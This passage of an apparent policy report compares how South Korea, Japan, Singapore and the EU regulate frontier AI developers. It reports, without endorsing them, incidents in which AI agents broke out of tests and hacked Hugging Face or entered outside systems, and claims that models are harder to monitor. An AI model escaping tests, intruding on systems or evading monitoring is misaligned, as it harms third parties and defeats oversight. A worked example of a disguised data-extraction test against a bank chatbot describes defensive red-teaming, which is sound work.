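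Campaigners wanted a law closer to the EU's, with bans on some uses. When the ministry published its draft decree in November 2025, they called the regulation "virtually non-existent", while industry said it would harm competitiveness (Lee 2025, *Draft decree for AI Basic Act spark backlash over limited scope*). The ministry refused to suspend the duties and kept the decree largely as drafted, but promised flexible enforcement (Yoo 2025, *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*).

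The government has been open about its reasons for light rules. The ministry said it had followed a principle of "minimum necessary regulation" and kept duties and penalties to a minimum, Digital Today reported. In its AI action plan, published in February 2026, the presidential council warned that overlapping rules could "seriously undermine national AI competitiveness". There is no such direct evidence from Ireland or Britain that competition for industry weakened a rule.

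The narrowing mostly affected high-impact uses, however, where strict duties would have fallen on Korean hospitals, banks and employers. Park found that the ministry changed little about the safety duty for the largest models. South Korea could be stricter there because no Korean company had to comply. If a Korean developer passes 10²⁶ operations, the ministry will have to enforce the duty against a company the government wants to succeed.

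### Support for the industry

In the amended text published by the Ministry of Science and ICT (2026), the chapter on developing AI technology and industry has 17 articles, while six articles elsewhere set out the main duties of AI companies. The 17 articles cover support for training data, data centres, start-ups, small companies, skilled workers, overseas expansion and technical standards.

The government wants South Korea to become one of the world's three leading AI powers. The goals in the national AI strategy council's *Korea AI Action Plan* (2026) include more computing infrastructure, Korean AI models and "AI regulatory innovation". President Lee Jae-myung's budget proposal for 2026 included 10.1 trillion won for AI, about three times the previous year's figure.

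The main amendments that took effect in 2026 increased this support. Since July, public bodies have had to give priority to AI products when they buy goods and services. Officials are not liable for losses from buying or using AI unless they acted deliberately or with gross negligence, The Asia Business Daily reported. This may encourage hesitant officials to try AI, but it also gives them less reason to check products carefully. Under the draft rules published in May, an industry association would confirm which products qualify for priority, with technical help from a standards body.

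The duties have yet to change, but the ministry has formed a task force to amend the Act. The action plan directed the ministry to protect people affected by AI as well as its users, to divide responsibilities clearly between developers, distributors and deployers, and to exclude general-purpose models from the high-impact category. In August 2026 the government also issued non-binding national AI ethics principles.

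### American pressure

South Korea sells a great deal to the United States and depends on it for defence, so American pressure might explain the light rules better than competition for AI companies does. The Business Software Alliance, whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, commented on the Korean plans in 2021 and again in 2025. CCIA (2025), another American industry group, objected to the draft decree. In *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), the Washington think tank ITIF asked the Assembly to narrow the Act's definitions. Park writes that the government considered American companies' views carefully because of the alliance, the risk of trade disputes and the need for access to American technology. In a joint fact sheet on trade in November 2025, South Korea committed not to discriminate against American companies in its digital rules or create unnecessary barriers for them.

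Pressure from the Trump administration cannot explain the Act's small fines, because the Assembly passed the Act in December 2024, before Donald Trump returned to office and imposed new tariffs. American pressure could have influenced the decree and the year without fines, which the ministry worked out during the trade negotiations of 2025. But Korean companies were also asking for lighter rules, and the available evidence does not show whose requests mattered more.

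American companies also failed to get some of what they wanted. CCIA asked the ministry to separate the duties of developers from those of businesses that build AI into their services, and to count only the final recipients of a service as users. The guidelines instead treated businesses that use AI as users and moved their duties to developers and distributors. This favoured Korean employers and hospitals over their software suppliers, some of which were American.

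### Verification under Article 30

Schwab and colleagues write in their abstract that no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on a model developer. Article 30 of the Korean Act, on verifying and certifying the safety and trustworthiness of AI, does not impose one either, since a developer can leave its model unverified without breaking the law. The article lets the ministry support companies that choose to have their AI verified or certified. A company offering high-impact AI must make an effort to obtain verification beforehand, and public bodies should give priority to verified products.

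Article 32 comes closer, because it requires a developer to assess risks and report the results. A company would probably have to test a frontier model to assess its risks. But the article doesn't prescribe a particular test or require an outside tester, and Schwab and colleagues treat risk assessment and evaluation as separate subjects, so their statement is consistent with Article 32.

### The six questions

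The Korean Act is binding, and its safety duty applies directly to the developers of the largest models, wherever they are based. It defines which models are covered much more clearly than what their developers must achieve. Developers assess their own models and send the results to the ministry, which can investigate. If a developer fails to comply, the ministry can order it to do so and then impose a very small fine, but it has suspended fines until at least January 2027.

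There is little evidence so far that the Act has changed what frontier developers do. The U.S. International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* advises American exporters to assess compliance before launching an AI product in South Korea. That suggests companies will at least have to review the law, but it does not show that any has made a model safer because of it.

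## Japan and Singapore: voluntary frameworks and testing standards

South Korea put a safety duty for frontier developers into law, while Japan and Singapore tried to influence the same companies through voluntary measures. Japan led work on an international code of conduct for AI developers, and companies now publish reports on how they follow it. Singapore wrote free software for testing AI products and tried to get its methods into international standards. Neither government could punish a company for ignoring the code or the software. By November 2026, Japan's government had decided that voluntary cooperation was not enough for the most capable models and was drafting a law with penalties.

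### The Hiroshima code of conduct

Japan held the G7 presidency in 2023. At the Hiroshima summit that May, the group began talks on generative AI that became known as the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP). In December its digital ministers adopted principles for everyone who develops or uses advanced AI, and a more detailed code of conduct for organisations that develop it. The code lists 11 actions (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *The HAIP Reporting Framework*), including identifying and reducing risks, reporting publicly, marking AI-generated content and developing technical standards. It sets no level of risk at which a developer should hold back a model, and a developer that ignores it faces no penalty.

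At first nobody tracked whether companies followed the code. In 2024, under Italy's presidency, the G7 asked the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a research and policy body of mostly rich countries, to find a way to do so. In February 2025 the OECD launched a voluntary questionnaire with 39 questions on subjects such as risk assessment, security and incident management. It publishes companies' answers in full.

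### Who has reported

The OECD's public list shows 25 reports from 2025 and 35 more from October and November 2026. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI took part in the first round, according to the OECD (2025), and Amazon joined that October. Meta and xAI did not take part. Large Japanese companies such as NTT, Fujitsu and SoftBank submitted reports, as did several very small consultancies and a Korean school.

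No Chinese company appears in either round of reporting. An organisation can report only if it is based in a country that belongs to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or has adopted the OECD's recommendation on AI. China meets none of these conditions, so the code's reporting system excludes the developers most likely to compete with American ones.

Governments seem able to persuade their own companies to report. Japanese organisations submitted nine of the 25 reports in 2025, more than any other country's, and French organisations submitted none. The OECD (2026) launched a second version of the questionnaire in Paris in May 2026, during France's G7 presidency, and French organisations then submitted ten of the next 35 reports. But companies that promise to report do not always do so promptly. France's Mistral AI promised in May to report but was not on the list in late November.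 SoftBank and Preferred Networks, a Japanese AI company, had reported in 2025 and promised to use the new version, but neither had done so by then.

### What the reports contain and omit

The OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting* found that many companies report attacking their own models to find weaknesses, releasing products in stages and having committees or board members who oversee AI. Developers of highly capable models also described capability thresholds, which trigger extra safeguards once a model can do certain dangerous things.

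The reports contain much less evidence that these measures work. Bogen and colleagues reviewed the first 24 reports, which ran from 9 to 60 pages. Companies described safety tests but rarely gave error rates or scores, and most did not separate what they were already doing from what they planned to do. This was partly because many of the questions amounted to "Does your organization do X?", which a company could answer with a yes and little detail. Some frontier developers mainly linked to documents they had already published. The Brookings Institution, which published the study, receives donations from Google, Microsoft and Amazon, but the study's criticisms of the reports apply to those companies too.

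*Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how large companies respond to AI risks, points out that a company could describe its risk management process without naming any of the risks it faces. It describes the second version of the questionnaire as an improvement. That version replaces open questions with structured ones, has separate questions for developers and for companies that build on their models, and covers AI agents and large-scale risks.

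The OECD does not check whether organisations' answers under the Hiroshima AI reporting framework are true. According to its *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, staff confirm only that an organisation is eligible, has answered every question and has supplied working links. The OECD then displays the organisation's name and logo under the "HAIP Brand", with a warning that this is neither an endorsement nor a certificate. It can remove an organisation that acts inconsistently with its report, but because the OECD does not investigate, someone else would have to discover the inconsistency.

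Participants strongly objected to ranking the reports, arguing that it would penalise honesty and put companies off. They may be right that a company would hide its problems if it expected a low score for admitting them. But without a comparison, a company that submits a careful report gets the same listing as one that submits an empty report, so it gains little from doing the work well. The clearest benefit companies have described is internal. Several said answering the questions had clarified who was responsible for what and had got engineers, lawyers and executives talking to one another.

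### Japan's law without penalties

Japan carried the Hiroshima principles into its domestic policy. The panel that prepared its AI law recommended that the state write guidelines based on the Hiroshima Process and that companies cooperate with them, according to a summary by Japan's AI Strategy Council. Parliament passed the law on 28 May 2025, and it took full effect on 1 September.

Japan's AI law, often called the AI Promotion Act, mainly aims to encourage AI. It set up a strategy headquarters led by the prime minister and requires the government to adopt a national AI plan. Companies have one general duty, to cooperate with the government's measures, according to a Cabinet Office outline of the law (2025). The outline also includes the goal of making Japan the easiest country in which to develop and use AI.

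Article 16 lets the government gather information, study cases in which AI has harmed people's rights, and give companies guidance and advice. According to Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan*, the government may also publish the name of a company that breaks its obligations. This could hurt a company that depends on its reputation in Japan, but the law sets no fines.

The guidelines the government issued in December 2025 are not binding, but they may matter in court. Clifford Chance's *Still no fines, still no mandates* (2026) advises companies that following them may help if an AI-related incident leads to scrutiny of whether directors did their duty. Guidance can thus gain some legal force without a change in the law, because directors who ignored it have a harder time defending their conduct.

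### The draft bill of November 2026

Japan revised its national AI plan after only about six months. Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks* reports that the government had in mind the growing risk of cyberattacks using models such as Claude Mythos. In the new plan, *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026), the government promised to review the AI law, expand Japan's AI safety institute and host an AI summit. It also repeated its aim of making Japan "the most AI-friendly country in the world".

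A government working group began discussing changes to the law in October and published an outline on 18 November. One of its reasons was that, under the voluntary approach, some companies had not cooperated with the government's Article 16 inquiries, according to Nihon Jiji Shimbun (2026), a Japanese news site. The outline did not identify the companies or the inquiries.

The proposed duties would fall on providers of AI that could play a central part in causing serious harm, for example through cyberattacks, chemical or biological terrorism, or unexpected behaviour by the AI itself. These providers would have to take safety measures and report serious harm. The government could demand information, make recommendations and issue orders. The duties would also cover foreign companies whose services reach a certain level of use in Japan. The outline puts the main responsibility on the company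 that supplies the model and takes a cautious approach to placing the same duties on businesses that only build it into their products.

On 27 November a government strategy panel described the draft bill in similar terms. *Japan to revise AI law to introduce penalties* (2026), a report from Japan's Jiji Press carried by Tuoi Tre News, says the duty to prevent cyberattacks was apparently written with OpenAI and Anthropic in mind. Ministers had not yet finished the bill or submitted it to parliament.

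The working group chose not to penalize developers directly for poor safeguards. A developer would face a penalty only if it failed to report as required or disobeyed the government, much as in South Korea. The size of the penalty is uncertain. *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth* (Faisal, 2026) gives a maximum fine of 100 million yen (about $628,000) and up to a year in prison, but the working group's outline contained no figures. A fine of that size would be about 30 times South Korea's maximum but still trivial for a frontier developer.

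Japan has also not decided how to judge which models are capable enough to be covered. Testing what models can do would avoid the gaps in South Korea's compute threshold, but someone has to run the tests, which may be why the outline also gives the safety institute a larger role.

### What companies asked for

The working group heard from six companies on 11 November. Anthropic's Japanese branch said voluntary efforts by developers were insufficient and supported clear rules for the most advanced models, including reports on serious incidents and a risk report every six months. It also proposed that a company's Hiroshima report should count towards its legal reporting duty. Anthropic has already filed two Hiroshima reports, so this would save it work. The proposal is also the best example of how a voluntary instrument could become part of a binding one, although the outline did not explicitly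 adopt it.

Google was more cautious. It warned against a rigid approach, asked the government not to impose duties before a model's release, and wanted incident reporting limited to cases such as those that had caused serious damage in Japan. SB Intuitions, SoftBank's language model company, was worried about competition and argued that Japanese companies alone would carry the burden if the rules did not reach services supplied from abroad. The exporters in Vogel and Kagan's account want their rivals bound by the rules for the same reason.

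Competition for the industry still influences the proposal. The outline stated that regulating AI development itself was inappropriate and that the policy of promoting AI to make Japan more competitive did not need to change. News On Japan's *Japan Discusses Regulatory Reforms to Promote AI* reported that in late November another government council was discussing how to relax rules that hinder AI and self-driving vehicles. As in South Korea, ministers are strictest about foreign companies' models.

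### Singapore's testing tools

Singapore has about six million people, so a developer could leave its market without losing much revenue. It has focused on making tools that companies and other governments might find useful. Its Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates and promotes the digital industry, introduced a testing toolkit called AI Verify in 2022. In 2023 it made the software free for anyone to use and modify, and set up the AI Verify Foundation to develop it. Google, IBM, Microsoft and Salesforce were among the foundation's first leading members.

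AI Verify has two parts. The first is a set of questions about how a company manages its AI, organised around 11 principles such as transparency, safety and accountability. The company answers them and keeps documents as evidence. The second is software that measures whether a model treats groups of people differently, how far its results can be explained, and how well it copes with altered inputs. The original software worked on models that make predictions, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan, and could not test chatbots. In 2024 the AI Verify Foundation released Project Moonshot, which runs standard sets of questions on language models and helps testers attack them.

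That May, IMDA and the foundation also published a non-binding governance framework for generative AI. It covers nine subjects, including incident reporting, security, independent testing and labelling AI-generated content. It suggests, for instance, that developers disclose basic safety information in a standard form, similar to a food label.

### One test from start to finish

Suppose a bank in Singapore has built a customer service chatbot on an American company's language model. It wants to know whether someone could trick the chatbot into revealing another customer's details. With invented numbers, a test might go like this:

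1. The bank's staff, or a testing firm they hire, connect the testing software to the chatbot and fill a test database with imaginary customers.
2. They write or select 500 prompts that try to extract those customers' details, some direct and others disguised, for example as a request from the bank's own technicians.
3. The software sends the prompts and records the replies. A program or a second AI model marks the replies that leak information, and staff check a sample of its decisions.
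4. The chatbot leaks details in 12 of the 500 replies, or 2.4 per cent.
5. The bank decides whether that is acceptable. If not, it might limit the chatbot's access to customer records, then repeat the test.

If real attackers made 100 such attempts a month, a leak rate of 2.4 per cent would mean two or three leaks a month. If the bank fixes the problem and the second test finds no leaks in 500 attempts, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.6 per cent, the usual statistical limit for a test of that size. That would allow a leak about every seven weeks. The test also doesn't cover tricks that the testers did not try.

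The government sets no pass mark at any stage. IMDA receives the results only if the bank shares them, and the American developer need not know about the test. The bank can fix its own product but not the underlying model.

There are good scientific reasons to avoid a pass mark. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) cites a statement by Britain's institute that evaluations cannot currently certify that a system is safe. A government seal might also lead customers to trust a product more than the test justifies. But a regulator can set a minimum requirement without certifying safety. It could require a bank to find no leaks in 500 attempts before launch and say that this does not prove safety. A bank that launched after 12 leaks would clearly have broken the rule.

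### American and international standards

In October 2023 Singapore and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a table matching AI Verify's checks to the parts of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. The American framework is also voluntary and, according to *Unmitigated?*, sets out 72 subcategories of practice. A company that has completed AI Verify can use the table to see how much of the American framework it has covered, which saves work if it sells in both countries. The AI Verify Foundation also mapped its framework to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations should manage AI.

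The match shows only that two documents deal with the same subject. One might require a company to run a test, while the other requires only a policy on testing. ISO/IEC 42001 adds an outside check because private auditors can certify that a company meets it. But they examine the company's management, and a well-managed company can still release a model that helps hackers.

Singapore has also helped draft ISO/IEC standards on testing language models. A small country can have real influence there because the drafters need methods that someone has already tried, and Singapore can bring software and practical experience, including results from its AI assurance sandbox. If the finished standard describes how to run and report a test but sets no minimum result, countries that adopt it will have comparable test results but will each have to decide which results are good enough.

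### The Singapore Consensus

In April 2025 more than 100 researchers met in Singapore to agree on priorities for AI safety research. They came from 11 countries, from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and from universities in the United States and China. The resulting Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities covers how to assess a system's risks, build systems that behave as intended, and keep control of them after release.

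Several things made it easy for both American and Chinese researchers to take part. Many were already in Singapore for ICLR, a major machine learning conference. Singapore's government is on good terms with Washington and Beijing, which Max Tegmark, an American physicist who helped organise the meeting, gave as a reason for holding it there. The country also has no frontier developer of its own to protect. The document concentrates on research that can benefit all rivals, just as competing airlines gain from knowing why a plane crashed. Nobody had to accept a limit on AI development, and the participants did not commit their governments or employers to anything.

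This gives some support to Tran's argument that a technically able country trusted by both powers can do things neither can do alone. But that argument ultimately requires countries to accept each other's test results, which is much harder than agreeing on which questions deserve research.

### Do voluntary tools lead to law?

Supporters of voluntary tools argue that these tools spread quickly and later become the basis for laws and contracts. Schwab and colleagues describe a version of this argument, "convergence through practice", in which companies begin with voluntary commitments, then adopt shared tests, and eventually face customers who expect those tests. South Korea's safety duty, for example, drew on non-binding summit declarations. A Texas law in force since January 2026 lets a company accused of a violation cite its compliance with NIST's framework, or another recognised one, as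 part of its defence. Because AI Verify matches much of the NIST framework, a company that used Singapore's tool would already have done some of the work needed for that defence.

Critics reply that voluntary tools give companies a safety label for almost no effort and make binding rules look unnecessary. The HAIP Brand fits the first criticism well, since a company can display it after answering a questionnaire that nobody checks. Hersey (2025), in *Big tech voluntary pledges on AI reporting bring confusion, summit hears*, reported that speakers at the Paris summit found the results of voluntary reporting patchy and thought legislation might be needed to understand the risks. In the survey by Schwab and colleagues, only 22 per cent of the provisions on general-purpose AI were in binding law.

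The second half of the criticism fits Japan less well. Voluntary tools did not prevent a stricter law for long, because the government was drafting penalties 18 months after it passed a law without any. The main reasons for the change were new dangers from AI and companies' refusal to answer questions, rather than the success of the voluntary tools. The voluntary system was most useful to lawmakers when companies refused to answer, because the refusals gave the government a documented reason to ask for stronger powers. The Hiroshima reports may supply some of the content of the new duties if ministers accept Anthropic's proposal.

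Singapore offers no comparable evidence. Its parliament passes narrow laws on AI where it sees a specific harm, and in 2024 it banned realistic fake images and recordings of election candidates. But Singapore has not made AI Verify or its generative AI framework compulsory, and its government has not faced a crisis over frontier models that would test whether it would. Critics cannot show that the tools prevented a law, since the government never proposed one. Because its market is so small, Singapore might well have chosen voluntary methods even without AI Verify.

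Neither country can identify a frontier developer that delayed a release or changed a model because of these instruments. The best evidence from Japan is that companies published practices most of the big developers already had, and that some improved their internal organisation in the process.

### The six questions

| Question | Japan's code, reports and 2025 law | Japan's draft bill | Singapore's tools |
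|---|---|---|---|
| Is it binding? | The law requires cooperation but has no penalties; the rest is voluntary | Yes, if parliament passes it | No |
| Does it reach the developer? | Yes, though it can decline to report | Yes, including foreign developers with enough use in Japan | Rarely; most users build on someone else's model |
| Does it state what passing means? | No | Not yet | No; each company decides |
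| Who checks? | The company; the OECD checks only that reports are complete | The government, with help from its safety institute | The company or a tester it hires |
| What happens on failure? | Guidance, and possibly public naming | A recommendation or order, then a penalty for disobeying | Nothing |
| Has it changed anyone's conduct? | Companies publish more about their practices | No | Companies have adopted the tests, but no frontier developer is known to have changed a model |

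## France and the European Union's rules for general-purpose models

European Union negotiators agreed on binding duties for developers of general-purpose models in December 2023, almost three years before Japan's government began drafting its own. France, Germany and Italy argued for a voluntary system until the last weeks of the talks. France had the most at stake, because three French researchers had just founded Mistral AI in Paris, and ministers hoped it would compete with American developers.

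The duties are part of the AI Act, an EU regulation that applies directly in all 27 member states. Most of the Act concerns "high-risk" systems, meaning AI in particular uses such as hiring software or medical devices. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models.

### The 2023 negotiation

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, from April 2021, had no rules for general-purpose models. CERRE explains that the Commission's officials assumed a company selling an AI system would have built most of it. That assumption no longer held after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, since one company's model could now be part of thousands of other companies' products. In June 2023 the European Parliament proposed duties for developers of "foundation models", its term for models that can be adapted to many tasks.

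Mistral lobbied against these duties. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, argued that the law should regulate products rather than the underlying models. Cédric O, France's digital minister until 2022, advised Mistral and held shares in it. He also helped organise an open letter in which more than 150 European executives warned that Parliament's draft would damage competitiveness. The German developer Aleph Alpha made similar arguments in Berlin.

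In November French, German and Italian officials rejected binding duties on models, and the talks nearly collapsed. In a short joint paper, the three governments argued that the risk lay in how people used AI, not in the technology. They proposed that developers follow codes of conduct and publish "model cards" describing each model's capabilities and limitations, with no penalties at first.

Negotiators reached a deal on the night of 8 December 2023. The French government was among the last to accept it, and national ambassadors approved the text on 2 February 2024. The table compares the three positions.

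| Duty | Parliament's draft | The three governments' paper | Final Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assess and reduce risks | All foundation models | None | Only models with "systemic risk" |
| Test the model | All foundation models, with outside experts as one suggested method | None | Only models with systemic risk |
| Document the model | Yes | Model cards | Yes, with exceptions for open-source models |
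| Check training data for bias and suitability | Yes | None | Dropped |
| Publish a summary of training data | Copyrighted material only | None | Yes, all content |
| Prevent illegal output | Yes, for generative models | None | No separate duty |
| Energy use | Reduce and record it | None | Record it |
| Report serious incidents | No specific duty | None | Only models with systemic risk |
| Maximum fine | 2 per cent of turnover or €10 million | None at first | 3 per cent of turnover or €15 million |

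The three governments lost on their main demand, since the duties are binding, but they had more success on scope. Parliament's draft would have required the developer of a medium-sized model to identify and reduce risks to health, safety and democracy, while the final Act mostly requires it to write documents. A smaller model with dangerous knowledge of biology is exempt from the safety duties unless the Commission adds it to the top group.

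In other respects the final Act is stricter than Parliament's draft. It added incident reporting, raised the fines and gave the Commission sole power to enforce the chapter.

The top group soon included a French model. Epoch AI estimates that Mistral Large 2, released in July 2024, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, twice the EU's threshold. In February 2024, Mistral had announced a partnership with Microsoft, which invested €15 million. Some members of the Parliament complained that France had asked them to protect an independent European company that turned out to have an American partner.

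### What the law requires

The Commission's guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if training it took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate text, speech, images or video. The developer must keep technical documents for the authorities, give information to companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Open-source developers are exempt from the first two duties unless their model poses systemic risk.

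The Act presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that figure, or of learning that it will. It can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate models below the line. The threshold is a tenth of South Korea's, so it covers more models, including some European ones. Developers in this group must also:

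- evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks;
- report serious incidents without undue delay;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against theft and attack.

The risks include chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

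### The Code of Practice

Those duties are broad, so the EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces them, appointed independent experts to write a more detailed Code of Practice. Nearly 1,000 people and organisations took part in the drafting. According to CERRE, the AI Office also worked out the text in a separate forum with a small group of mostly American developers. The Commission published the Code in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to developers in the systemic risk group.

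A developer that follows the safety chapter first writes a framework for managing risk. For each main danger, the developer defines levels of risk, where possible in terms of what a model can do, and decides which levels are acceptable. It then tests each new model, normally with independent evaluators as well as its own staff. If the risk is unacceptable, the developer must reduce it to an acceptable level before going ahead. It sends the AI Office a report on the model by the time of release.

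The Code also sets deadlines for reporting incidents, and the deadlines depend on the harm. A developer has two days to report that its model was involved in serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model, and ten days for a death.

The EU's Code of Practice is far more specific than the Hiroshima code, which Japan led, or the South Korean Act, but it lets each developer choose the level of risk it will accept. Two companies could find that their models are equally able to help make a virus. One could release its model while the other held back, and both would be following their own frameworks. The AI Office can object to a framework that is too permissive, but the Code sets no common limit on risk for it to apply.

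Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral were among the first signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No Chinese developer was on the first list. Companies that refuse to sign must still comply with the law and show how they do so by other means.

### Why a standard gives more legal protection

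If a company follows a harmonised standard, meaning a European standard that the Commission has accepted in support of a law, authorities presume that it complies with that law. Following the Code creates no such presumption. For example, if a developer followed a harmonised standard on testing for biological risks, the AI Office would have to start by presuming that it had complied, even if the Office thought the tests were too light. A developer that followed the Code can use it as evidence, but the Office can still conclude that the Act required more.

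Signing the Code has practical advantages. The Commission said it would focus on whether signatories keep their commitments, and it can take those commitments into account when it sets a fine. The Act lets developers rely on the Code until a harmonised standard exists, but CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies, have concentrated on high-risk systems.

The original Act let the Commission strengthen the Code by approving it through a formal legal measure, which would have given it general validity across the EU. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) removed that power on the ground that such codes have limited legal effect.

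The Code's weak status is not necessarily bad for safety. If company employees drafted a lenient standard, the AI Office would have to presume that lenient testing was enough. But under the Code, the Office can demand more as models improve.

### The Digital Omnibus

Regulation 2026/1744 is better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Commission proposed it on 19 November 2025, and it entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. That was six days before most of the high-risk rules were due to apply. It made these changes:

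- Rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026.
- Rules for AI in products such as medical devices will apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.
- Most of the Act no longer applies directly to machinery. The Commission must write equivalent requirements into the machinery law by August 2028.
- Companies must support their staff in learning about AI, where previously they had to ensure that staff knew enough.
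- Generative AI systems already on the market by 2 August 2026 got four more months to add machine-readable marks to their output.

The Omnibus also tightened some rules. It banned AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, and it gave the AI Office more power over products that companies build on their own models. Parliament and the governments did not accept all of the European Commission's proposal, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025). The Commission had wanted to drop companies' duty to ensure their staff know enough about AI, and to tie the start dates of the high-risk rules to the completion of standards. The final law kept a weaker version of the duty and set fixed dates.

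The delay did not affect the general-purpose chapter. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes that the Commission's powers over model developers were separate from the high-risk rules.

### Late standards as a reason for delay

The Omnibus justifies the new dates mainly by citing delays in writing standards and setting up national authorities. In 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to write standards for high-risk systems by April 2025. They missed the deadline, and the first draft standard reached public consultation only in October 2025.

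A company can comply with the Act without a standard, but it has to work out what "appropriate" accuracy or human oversight means and then persuade an authority. That could cost a small firm a great deal, so the argument for more time was reasonable. But delaying the law until the standards are ready lets a committee postpone it by finishing late. The companies that wanted the delay also employ many of the people who write the standards. No evidence suggests that anyone worked slowly on purpose, but the system gives the writers little reason to hurry.

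Governments caused some of the delay too. The Chinese business outlet Yicai reported that by March 2026 only eight member states had told the Commission which body would be their contact point, though the deadline had been August 2025. Governments that had not set up their regulators then voted for more time because the regulators were not ready.

### Who asked for the delay

European companies pressed hardest in public. In July 2025 more than 40 chief executives, including those of Airbus, the chip equipment maker ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the Act's rules, including those for general-purpose models. The Commission refused, and four months later it proposed delaying only the high-risk rules. Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister, had already strengthened the critics' case with his 2024 report on European competitiveness, which called for rolling the Act back,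 as CERRE notes.

In 2025, the Swedish and Polish governments called for a pause. The day before the Commission published its proposal, France and Germany jointly asked for a twelve-month delay to the high-risk rules. The final delay for uses such as hiring was sixteen months.

The American government also pushed for lighter regulation. Vice-President JD Vance attacked heavy regulation at the Paris summit, and in April 2025 the US mission in Brussels objected to the Code of Practice. Days after the Omnibus proposal, the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, linked lower steel tariffs to changes in the EU's digital rules. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that Donald Trump had threatened tariffs after the EU fined Google.

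American pressure may have made the Commission more willing to propose changes, but it poorly explains what those changes were. The rules that matter most to American frontier developers took effect on schedule, while the EU postponed the rules that European manufacturers, banks and employers had complained about. As in South Korea, domestic companies gained the most.

### Enforcement since August 2026

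The Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test models, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). For a company with revenue of 1 trillion won, the largest possible fine would be a thousand times the Korean maximum.

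Weeks earlier, OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic had disclosed that its models had entered three outside organisations' systems during tests. Yicai reported that Brando Benifei, who had led the Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company's blog post. Euractiv reported that OpenAI did notify the EU under the Act.

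The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Commission said more than 30 companies had received them, and *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that the recipients were in the United States, Europe and Asia. Most had to explain how they complied with copyright rules. Some developers of the most advanced models also had to describe their security, the access they gave outside evaluators and how they monitored use after release, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. A company that ignores a request gets another, and can then be fined for not answering.

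On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and mentioned recalls. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, observed that the Commission had not publicly raised its power to recall models in connection with actual incidents before. By October the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic about their incidents because it considered the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). In November it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

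The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) describes the questions as a step before any formal investigation, and by early December the Commission had announced no order or fine against a model developer. But the AI Office has had its powers for only four months, and the Irish data protection authority often took years to reach a first draft decision.

The summer's incidents may also fall outside the Act. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test. The Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so a developer can argue that its duties had not begun. The Commission can reply that the duty to assess systemic risk expressly covers risks from developing a model. If the developers win that argument, the Act will not cover the stage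 at which some of the worst recent incidents happened.

Staffing is another limit. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people in July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), far fewer than Britain's AI Security Institute. A report by the think tank Pour Demain, cited by Lawfare, recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. In an open letter in November, Pour Demain and others urged EU leaders to use the full range of powers and to build the capacity to check developers' claims, because the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves.

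Before August 2026, the Commission had to negotiate for access to general-purpose models. According to Blockport's *EU in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic over model access*, OpenAI offered in May to let the Commission examine its latest system, while Anthropic had met officials four or five times without making such an offer. The Commission can now require access, but it needs staff who can use it.

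### Does the Act have a Brussels effect?

The Act directly binds foreign developers only for models they offer in the EU. A Brussels effect would occur if they also followed its rules elsewhere. Schwab and colleagues present both sides of a dispute about this.

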